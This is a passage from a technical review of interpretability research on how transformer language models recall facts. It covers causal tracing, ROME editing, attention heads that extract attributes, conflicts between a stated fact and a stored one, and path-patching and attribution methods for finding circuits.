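In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a larger effect than restoring attention outputs, consistent with the earlier work. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the Qwen-based DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, concentrated in the fourth layer.

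Choe and colleagues then tried to confirm this with the same kind of severing test that Meng's group used. They restored a clean vector but kept the output of either attention or the MLP at its corrupted value in the layers where the effects had been most concentrated. The table gives the share of the restoration effect that was lost.

| Model | Loss when attention stays corrupted | Loss when the MLP stays corrupted |
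|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Restoring attention had helped the two Qwen-based models a lot, yet they lost almost nothing when attention stayed corrupted. Choe and colleagues explain that information can take other routes when one attention layer is disabled, whereas an MLP layer works on a single position and has no alternative route.

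The test's design would produce the same gap even without a detour. Attention at the last subject token collects information from the earlier subject tokens, which are still noisy in this run. Restoring the vector at the last subject token doesn't repair them, so later attention layers gather mostly noisy information whether or not the researcher holds their outputs fixed. An MLP layer has only the restored vector as its input, so it can produce a nearly clean output, and holding that output fixed removes a real contribution. Restoring an attention output is a different intervention because it inserts a result that the model computed from clean earlier tokens. The small losses in the table are therefore weak evidence against a role for attention.

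For a more direct test, Choe and colleagues set the attention or MLP outputs to zero for five consecutive layers. They scored the top 50 tokens much as Geva's group had, but also accepted near-synonyms of the Wikipedia words. The threshold was strict, accepting "combat" for "fight" but not "movie" for "cinema". Removing early MLP outputs substantially lowered the scores in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, removing early attention outputs also lowered them substantially.

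Choe and colleagues conclude that early attention contributes more than the MLP layers in Qwen-based models, but their results for other models are less uniform. Restoring layer outputs in the wider Qwen family showed that both attention and MLP layers contribute, as did removing them in the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results. Early attention also had a notable effect in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing early attention clearly lowered the share of subject-related tokens, although restoring attention showed no clear effect.

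The data therefore support the narrower claim that early attention matters more in Qwen-based models than in most GPT and Llama models, but the MLP layers still matter in all of them. The cause of this difference is unknown. Choe and colleagues compared the width of the MLP layers, the number and type of attention heads, the tokenizer and the vocabulary size, and none of these explained it. The DeepSeek models generally resembled the model they were built on, so whatever causes the pattern survives further training. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before.

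### Storing facts or assembling a name

Choe and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as evidence that early attention layers store facts. A simpler explanation may be that restoring early attention helps the model join the tokens of a name. Most names consist of several tokens, and the model has to join them before it can retrieve facts about the name. Only attention can move information from "Beats" to the position of "Music".

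Meng and colleagues had already raised both possibilities in 2022, when they found that early attention had a larger effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention might store more of the facts in those models, or that the models might have to process the subject's name within one or two layers because they have fewer layers overall. Choe and colleagues doubt the second explanation because GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium have even fewer layers and show no clear effect of attention at the subject.

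Other work shows that early attention does join tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes how early layers integrate local context and turn raw token embeddings into representations of concepts or entities, a process called detokenization. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that attention concentrates more on the previous five positions in early layers than in later ones. In the first few layers, attention outputs are also larger than MLP outputs.

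Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the roles of attention and the MLP in Llama 2-7B. They split in two English words that the model normally processes as one token. The model reconstructs nearly the same vector from "po" and "or" as for the intact word "poor", for example, but it does not recover "error" well from "err" and "or".

These two words share their second token, so any difference at that position must come from the first. When Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one early attention layer from a successful split into a failed one, the resulting vector moved 53% of the way towards the successful word. For pairs that share the first token, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier token, and the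 MLP combines it with the token already there. The effect is largely specific to joining word pieces, since copying the same attention output between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed 6% of the gap.

Busigin and Pinter examined twelve models. Those with rotary positional encoding, a common way of representing token order, took one to five layers to join the pieces of a split word, while those with learned position vectors took five to ten. A peak in the fourth layer, as in the two small Qwen-based models, would fit the faster group. However, Busigin and Pinter tested split words, not names of people or companies, and a name whose parts are complete words may need different processing.

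Choe and colleagues tested this alternative, that early attention only assembles names, with 100 prompts whose subjects are single tokens and so need no assembly. The effect of early attention persisted. The restoration effect was still more concentrated in early attention in the two Qwen-based models than in the GPT models, while GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B still relied on early MLP layers. In all four models, the relation token right after the subject became more important.

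This rules out name assembly as the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that attention stores the facts. At a single-token subject, the causal mask lets attention read only from the subject token and the tokens before it. The earlier tokens contain no information about the subject, so the effect of restoring the attention output must come from the position attending to itself. Restoring that output in a noisy run would help whether it contains memorised attributes or a clean copy of the subject's identity that later MLP layers use.

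A better way to separate these explanations would be to remove the attention outputs for single-token subjects and check whether the attributes still appear while the subject remains identifiable. Name assembly may still account for part of the effect in longer names, because the comparison shows that the difference between families persists, but not that it is equally large.

### Where the fact is and where an edit works

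Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that maps a key k, which represents the subject, to a value v, which contains its properties. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a value that produces "Paris" and changes the matrix to

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

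C summarises the keys of other text, which helps limit changes to other memories. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject. On a standard test with GPT-2 XL, the edit succeeded for 99.8% of facts. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence that middle MLP layers store factual associations.

If that inference were sound, edits should work best in the layers where causal tracing locates the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J. Tracing located many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. For each fact, Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, measured as

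rewrite score = (P′ − P) / (1 − P)

P is the probability of the new, false answer before the edit, and P′ is its probability afterwards. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

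ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation to explain. This weakens the evidence from the rewrite score alone, but Hase and colleagues got the same result with other editing methods and with scores for paraphrases and unrelated subjects.

They also changed the editing task to resemble causal tracing more closely, for example by erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite a noisy subject, a task close to causal tracing. Even then, the best strategy was to ignore the tracing result and edit an early-to-middle layer.

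Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute, because information accumulates across layers. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing locates information in the vectors of a normal run, whereas editing tests where an intervention can change the output. Tracing did help to choose which token position to edit, since ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens.

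*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a mechanism for the mismatch. It shows that a rank-one edit has about the same effect as changing an activation along one direction, and that such a change can work through a dormant pathway, one that the model does not normally use for the fact. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer whose weights never contained the fact, which explains why edits work in so many places. This also undermines ROME as evidence for Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, because an edit can make a middle MLP layer supply an answer even if that layer did not supply the original one.

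## How attention heads extract the attribute from the subject

The MLP layers at "Music" add support for "iPod" and "cloud" as well as "Apple", but only the owner completes the prompt correctly, so a later step has to favour "Apple" over the rest. There are two main accounts of this step. According to Geva and colleagues, the last position uses the relation to query the subject's vector, and attention delivers the requested attribute. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue that some parts of the model respond to the subject and others to the relation. Each part favours a range of answers, and the model picks the correct one because both kinds of part favour it.

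### Extraction events

To find out whether the last position receives "Apple" itself or something that later layers turn into "Apple", Geva and colleagues took the update that each attention layer adds there and decoded it separately with the logit lens. They counted an extraction event whenever

top token of E a(l) = the model's final answer

Here a(l) is the update from layer l, and E is the model's output matrix.

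In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of prompts had an extraction event in at least one layer, with an average of about two such layers per prompt. These events occurred in the same upper layers where blocking attention to the subject harms predictions most, which suggests that attention often delivers the attribute itself. Geva and colleagues then repeated the count while blocking the last position from attending to various tokens.

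| Blocked positions | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Subject tokens | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All non-subject tokens | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All non-subject tokens except the last position | 42.1% | 44.4% |
| Everything except the last subject token and the last position | 44.4% | 34.8% |

In GPT-2 XL, extraction partly recovers when the last position can attend only to itself and the last subject token. Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is concentrated at these two positions. GPT-J does not show the same recovery. Its extraction rate under this restriction is 34.8%, lower than when the last position can attend to the whole subject and all other tokens are blocked.

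About 30% of prompts still have an extraction event even when the last position cannot attend to the subject. The relation tokens may have relayed information about the subject, or the relation alone may have been enough to rank a common answer, such as "London", first.

The count is also strict, because an event requires "Apple" to rank first in a single layer's update. An update that ranks it second does not count, and neither do several small updates that together determine the answer. The absence of an event is therefore weak evidence that attention contributed nothing.

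MLP updates at the last position produced the final answer as their top token in 31.3% of GPT-2 XL prompts. Attention had already extracted the answer in some of these cases but not in others, so attention is the main extraction mechanism but not the only one.

### Selection and the mappings inside heads

Attention usually promotes the attribute over many candidates that outrank it in the subject's vector, rather than copying an attribute that already ranks first there. Geva and colleagues checked the attribute's rank in that vector at each extraction event. The average rank was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, whereas the attribute ranked first in the attention update.

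This result does not show that the relation determines which attribute the head extracts. A head that always turns a basketball player's vector into "basketball" would cause the same jump in rank, even if the question were about the player's country.

A head can make such a conversion because of its value and output matrices. Its contribution from subject position s to the last position r is

A(r, s) × x(s) W_V W_O

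A(r, s) is the attention weight, and the product W_V W_O is fixed after training. If x(s) contains a component that identifies the iPod, and W_V W_O maps that component to a direction that makes "Apple" a more likely output, the head effectively stores the pair iPod–Apple.

Geva and colleagues searched for such pairs by computing

G = Eᵀ W_V W_O E

Each entry of G estimates how strongly the head would promote one token if its input were the embedding of another. A head matched if the attribute was among the ten highest entries for any of the subject's tokens. At least one head matched in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the matches were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads that each extracted the attribute for at least 10% of prompts contained hundreds of pairs, such as "Korean" with "Seoul" and "Blackhawks" with "Chicago".

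The analysis is approximate because these heads receive enriched vectors, not embeddings. A head may map the enriched vector to the right attribute even if G shows no match, and a match in G may not contribute to the model's answer. Geva and colleagues also do not report how often matches would occur by chance.

Some of the pairs look more like clues in a name than facts about the subject. One head links "van" in "Philippus van Limborch" to "Amsterdam", and another links "oglu" to "Turkish". A model could use such pairs to guess correctly about a person even if it has stored no facts about them.

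### Adding partial support

Chughtai and colleagues examined 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an older research model, and found similar types of heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model.

The researchers used direct logit attribution, which applies the logit lens to each component's output separately. Apart from normalisation, which they treat as a scaling factor, the conversion to token scores (logits) is linear, so they can calculate how much each component adds to the score of "Italy". They also split each head's output by source position to separate the contribution from "Colosseum" from the contribution from "country of".

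They found four sources of support:

- **Subject heads** get more than ten times as much support for the correct answer from the subject tokens as from the relation tokens. They tend to extract the same attributes whatever the question, so one of them still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They promote many countries or many sports, with no particular preference for the correct one.
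- **Mixed heads** draw substantial support from both.
- **MLP layers at the last position** promote many answers of the requested type, much like relation heads.

The model's ranking for the Colosseum prompt fits this account. "Italy" comes first, followed by "Albania", which is the wrong country, and "Rome", which is a correct location for the Colosseum but isn't a country. The following scores are invented to show how addition can produce the right answer.

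| Candidate | Support from the subject | Support from the relation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rome | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Albania | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The subject's support alone would select Rome, and the relation's support alone would select Albania. Italy is second in both columns but has the highest sum. If these were the only candidates, the softmax would give Italy a 36% probability from either column alone and 69% from the sum. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one, so an answer needs reasonable support from both sources.

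One of the mixed heads shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation tokens contribute 1.08 to the score for "games" and 1.03 to the score for "basketball". The subject tokens contribute more to "basketball" (0.40) than to "games", so the head's total output is higher for "basketball" (1.43) than for "games" (1.35).

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. The balance varied between relations. Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution to the output and measured the loss, which rises as the correct answer becomes less likely. For country prompts, removing the subject heads' contribution raised the loss from 0.51 to about 1.8, and removing the relation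 heads' contribution raised it to about 4.1. For sports prompts, removing the subject heads' contribution raised the loss only from 0.68 to about 0.8.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar split between heads in a small transformer trained under controlled conditions. One head attended to the most recent subject and another to the most recent relation token, as the paper's theory had predicted.

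### Whether recall combines the subject and the relation

In the account by Geva and colleagues, recalling a single fact already combines information, because the relation affects what the model extracts from the subject. In a purely additive model, the subject and relation contribute separately, and their contributions meet only in the sum:

score(answer) = S(subject, answer) + R(relation, answer)

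A model of this form cannot answer every factual question. Suppose Anna was born in France and works in Spain, while Bruno was born in Spain and works in France. For the model to answer correctly, switching the question from "works in" to "was born in" must shift the scores towards France for Anna and towards Spain for Bruno. But R does not depend on the person, so the shift is the same for both. A model that answers all four questions correctly must let the subject and relation interact somewhere.

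The prompts that Chughtai and colleagues list do not test this case. Their questions about the Eiffel Tower ask for its city, country and continent, so the type of answer alone distinguishes the relations. Additive support may be enough for these facts but not for factual recall in general.

Chughtai and colleagues also found some interaction, but only in a handful of cases, which they considered relatively unimportant in their data. In one case, a subject head attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city, which is the kind of relation-dependent query that Geva's group had proposed.

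The researchers found a different form of interaction in Pythia-6.9b. One relation head favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation tokens. When they stopped the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head no longer favoured the correct sport. Information about the player had evidently reached the relation tokens before the head read from them.

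Newer evidence suggests that the relation has more control over what the model reads. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts of the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer depends on the year.

Changing the relation altered which heads attended to the last subject token far more than changing the year did. Niwa and colleagues selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most with the relation. On separate prompts, they removed only what these heads carried from the last subject token to the last position. The model then gave fewer correct answers, which supports the claim that the relation helps control extraction.

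The year comes first in the prompt, so it can also change the subject's vector. Niwa and colleagues copied the vector at the last subject token from a prompt about one year into the same prompt about another year. This raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered the score of the second year's answer, and barely affected answers for other years. A general "year" component, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The subject's vector therefore contains information specific to the combination of person and year, in addition to any separate information about each.

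The last position also attends directly to the year, and upper MLP layers use this information to favor the right answer. Niwa and colleagues found that the contributions of the two routes are additive and that the model uses both on most prompts. Recall can therefore combine information within one route and also add the results of separate routes.

Popovič and Färber (2026) provide weaker evidence on the same question in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They trained simple classifiers on internal vectors from three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model to identify which of five relations a text expressed. Classifiers using the full outputs of individual attention heads were about 90% accurate. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the classifiers used only what the heads had drawn from the last token of the subject.

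That is still well above the 20% expected by chance, which is consistent with the relation influencing what heads read from the subject. But the subject can also help a classifier identify the relation, since texts about actors and rivers usually express different relations. The classifiers show that these outputs contain information about the relation, but they don't show that the model uses it to select the attribute.

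### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A prompt can also supply an answer that conflicts with what the model has learned. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, favoured the answer in the prompt over the one it had learned in 96% of cases.

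Several attention heads promoted the stated answer, "Google", by copying it to the last position. Two other heads also attended mainly to "Google" but lowered its score. This favoured the stored answer, "Apple", without extracting it from the subject, so "Apple" could win without any increase in its own score. This kind of competition fits the additive account, since copying and suppression can change the same score without any component comparing the two facts.

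Ortu and colleagues removed the two suppressing heads, which lowered the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied these heads' attention weights from the last position to the stated answer by five, the share rose from 4% to 50%. They applied the multiplier after the softmax, so the other attention weights did not change.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, but first had to refilter the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had intended to include only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement, but for GPT-2 small, only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts met this condition. On the refiltered set, multiplying the attention weights by five raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. Dotsinski and colleagues call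 this an ablation, although it strengthens the connection instead of removing it.

In further tests, the balance depended heavily on the wording. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 small gave the stored answer about half the time without any intervention. The repeated sentence had apparently encouraged copying.

Strengthening the two heads on these questions reduced stated answers from 2,171 to 175, but factual answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. The remaining prompts, more than 1,300, produced neither. This is further evidence that the heads suppress the stated answer instead of retrieving the stored one.

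Even the factual answers may not always come from memory. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers and electronics, and many of the product names contained the answer. For example, the model could copy "Microsoft" from the subject "Microsoft Office 2007". After the intervention, factual answers outnumbered stated ones only in the vehicle, computer and telecommunications categories.

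The small set of controlling heads was also much harder to find in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues tried disabling the head that most favoured the stated answer and, separately, strengthening the two heads that most favoured the stored one. These interventions raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The newer model may use more heads for this, or the logit lens may have missed the heads that matter.

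## Path patching: testing one route at a time

Attention knockout shows that information moves from one position to another, but not which component then uses it. Suppose blocking the last position's attention to "Music" in layer 20 lowers the probability of "Apple". The vector normally added by that attention might raise the score of "Apple" directly, or it might change the query of a head in layer 25 and so where that head attends. Knockout can't distinguish these cases. Replacing a head's whole output can't either, because the change spreads to everything downstream. Path patching confines the change to one route, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver.

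### The procedure

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The sender is usually one attention head. The receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its output scores.

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and on an altered prompt, and save the internal vectors from both runs.
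2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its value from the altered prompt. Hold all other heads at their clean outputs, so that none of them can pass the change on.
3. Save the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the saved one. Let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the change in the output scores.

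The usual measure is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one. The following figures are invented.

| Intervention | Score difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| Replace the head's output everywhere | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Replace it only on the direct route to the output | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The direct route accounts for 0.5 of the total loss of 2.0, so most of the head's effect passes through other components. To find them, the researcher makes each later head the receiver in turn. If changing only the query of one later head lowers the difference to 1.8, the first head works largely by changing where the later head attends. The losses from separate routes may not add up to 2.0, because the softmax and the MLP layers are nonlinear and a change on one route can alter the effect of another.

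Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers respond to the change in step 2, so their "direct" routes exclude other heads but can pass through MLP layers.

### Following two names through GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Unlike factual recall, the task doesn't require stored knowledge, since both names are in the prompt and the model only has to choose the one that isn't repeated. GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher score in 99.3% of cases, with an average score difference of 3.56. The altered prompts kept the sentence structure but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

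The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first found the heads that affect the scores directly, then made those heads the receivers and looked for the heads that influence them. The resulting circuit, a subset of components that carries out the task, contains 26 of the model's 144 heads and runs in three main stages.

Two groups of heads detect the repeated name at the second "John". Three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and four induction heads attend to the word after it, "went". The induction heads can find "went" because two previous-token heads have copied information about "John" to its position. Both groups mainly pass on where the first "John" is, not the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from prompts where this position signal was different. This did at least 88% as much damage as altering the heads in the next stage.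 Changing the name but not its position did less than 8% as much.

**Suppressing the repeated name.** Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from the last position to the second "John" and copy this signal to the last position. Using path patching, the researchers found that these heads affect the answer through the queries of the heads that copy a name. When the researchers altered this route, the copying heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

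The S-inhibition heads send both the position of the repeated name and its identity. By reversing the two signals separately, Wang and colleagues found that

score difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. The identity signal t is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the prompt. With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model's output favored "John" nearly as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

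Three name-mover heads attend from the last position to "Mary" and raise its score. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, then by the model's output matrix. The head's copy score is how often the same name ranked among the top five tokens. It was above 95% for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name-mover heads lower the scores of the names they attend to.

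Information about "John" therefore helps produce the answer "Mary". Path patching shows that information from the second "John" position changes where later heads attend. Blocking attention from the last position to the second "John" would probably damage the answer, but a researcher with only that result might wrongly conclude that the answer is stored there.

### How much the circuit explains

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages over altered prompts. The circuit alone kept 87% of the original score difference. But a smaller version without the negative heads and several others came even closer to the full model, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09 points. Backup heads complicate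 these tests because they take over when the name movers are missing.

The study also didn't trace the MLP layers. Removing a single MLP layer usually did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

A better test of the explanation is whether it predicts errors. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" should make it prefer the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence named John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

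*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to test a whole explanation at once. The test keeps the clean input on every path the explanation lists and uses an altered input on all others. If the explanation is complete, the output should stay the same.

They applied this to induction in a two-layer model without MLP layers. In the standard account, one head records which token came before each token, and a later head uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the effect of the model's two induction heads. Adding paths for longer matches and for a general tendency to repeat earlier tokens raised this to 73.5%. The test only measures whether the listed paths are sufficient. If several components contribute to the same answer, a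 list that includes most of them can pass even though the model uses them all.

### Reuse in a larger model and another task

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used ordinary activation patching to find the same three name-copying heads in the same model, in about seven minutes on a CPU.

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether the circuit exists beyond GPT-2 small. They found all its types of heads in GPT-2 Medium, with some differences. The most important head for the score difference was a single negative head that attended only to the second "John" and lowered that name's score.

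They then examined a task about coloured objects. After one solved example, the prompt lists "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" on the table, and the model has to name the pencil's colour. Of the 32 heads that ranked among the most important 2% for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. In both tasks, the same kinds of heads detect the repeated word ("pencil" here) and copy the answer.

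In the middle stage, inhibition heads in the names task signal which name to avoid, whereas three "content gatherer" heads in the colours task signal which object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these three heads from attending to the relevant words in the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to random guessing among three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

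The inhibition heads were active in the colours task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit work as it does for names, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads responded as expected from the names circuit, which is better evidence of reuse than the overlap, since the overlap depends on the 2% cut-off. But both tasks require copying one item from a list, and Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit found in GPT-2 small for choosing a larger number has essentially no overlap with the one for names.

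The circuit varies even within the names task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced individual prompts and found that the prompts form clusters with different circuits. In GPT-2, the clusters depended mainly on the order of the two names' roles, while in Pythia they depended more on the wording. A circuit averaged over many prompts may therefore combine several mechanisms.

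### What the altered prompt measures

Patching detects only differences between the two prompts, so the choice of altered prompt determines which heads appear to matter. Using three different new names removes the repetition, so the heads that detect it affect the result. If the altered prompt only swaps Mary and John, it still contains a repeated name, and much of what these heads compute stays the same.

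In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences in GPT-2 small by replacing each head's whole output. One of the four induction heads ranked second among all 144 heads with three new names, but all four fell out of the top 26 with swapped names.

The direction of the replacement also matters. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the loss from putting a head's altered output into the clean run with the gain from putting its clean output into the altered run. They call the difference the interaction:

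interaction = loss in the clean run − gain in the altered run

Comparing the two directions of patching shows how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. With swapped names, the two directions ranked the heads similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. With three new names, the correlation was 0.51, and only 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. All nine heads that detect repetition or support its detection ranked in the top 26 by loss, but only one did by gain. Restoring one of these heads in the altered run does little because its contribution depends on other heads being active at the same time.

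Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show how the choice of altered input can separate recognising a number from using its value. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number up to 100, and the model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Giving one head an input in which noise had corrupted the number lowered this to 82.5%, but when the head received an input with a different number, the rate was 88.0%. Noise disrupts both recognition and the use of the value, while a different number changes only the value, so the head probably helps the model recognise that the token is a number, whichever number it is.

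In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) consider this dependence a weakness. They examined prompts that end like "from the year 1732 to the year 17", which require a number above 32. Earlier researchers had altered these prompts by changing the starting year to one ending in "01". Ferrando and Voita found that the heads responsible for the comparison were still important when the starting year ended in "01", since "00" would still be a wrong answer, but were less important when it ended in "00".

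Their objection applies to any claim that patching finds "the" circuit for a task. But the number experiment shows that the choice of alteration also makes the method precise. Readers need to know both kinds of prompt to interpret a patching result.

### Attribution patching

Path patching is slow because every pair of sender and receiver needs its own runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to the connections between components:

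estimated change in L = (e_altered − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

L is the outcome, such as the score difference, and e is the vector that one component passes to another. The gradient ∂L/∂e, computed on the clean prompt, is the rate at which L changes with e. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide these values for every connection in the model.

The estimate assumes that L keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the altered vector. If the effect levels off, the estimate is too large. In a small model that completes documentation for Python code, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real patching effects and were about twice as large on average. The method also fails if the gradient is zero. This happens when L measures how far the output has moved from the original, because L is then at its minimum before any change.

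Despite these errors, the method recovered previously published circuits better overall than ACDC, an automated search that uses real patching. Finding a circuit only requires separating important connections from unimportant ones, so the estimated effect sizes don't have to be exact. The published circuits are imperfect, though, so agreement with them is limited evidence of accuracy. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most connections and then testing the rest with real patching.

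Later methods try to improve this trade-off. *RelP* (2025) proposes relevance patching. In tests on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models of up to 7 billion parameters, it matched real patching on the names task more closely than attribution patching did, often by a wide margin. The altered prompts in these tests only swapped the two names. This may be an easy case for an approximation, since Vaidvanathan and colleagues found small interactions with such prompts. *APP* (2025), which combines path patching with pruning to reduce computation, warns that automatically discovered circuits can be noisy and can omit components that lower the correct answer's score. Attribution graphs, which trace effects between learned features instead of whole heads, have become important in research on two-hop questions.

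### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita's method needs no altered prompt. It starts from the final vector at the last position and works backwards. The method scores each contribution z to a vector y in the residual stream by how close it is to y:

proximity(z) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

importance(z) = proximity(z) / sum of all proximities

‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. Suppose the contributions are (4, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (3, 1). Their proximities are 2, 1 and 0, so their importances are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The method keeps contributions whose importance is above a threshold, such as 0.03, and repeats the calculation for the vectors they came from.

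On the names task, this took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 prompts, versus a reported 8 minutes for ACDC. The routes contained most of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, plus several that were active on almost every prompt. These general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods, also describes the routes as larger and more generic than path-patching circuits, but reports that both methods generally supported the same conclusions.

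With this faster method, a contribution can score highly because it makes up a large part of a vector, even if it doesn't affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". One that opposes the total can score zero, as in the example, even if it changes the answer. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so it traces what a head carried but not what made the head attend there. It therefore doesn't capture the main effect of the S-inhibition heads, which was to change where other heads attended.

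### Recall routes during training

Because information flow routes take little compute to find, researchers can compare many versions of a model. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) did this for factual recall in *Time Course MechInterp*, using 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. They used 160 facts in ten relations, such as a country's capital or a film's director.

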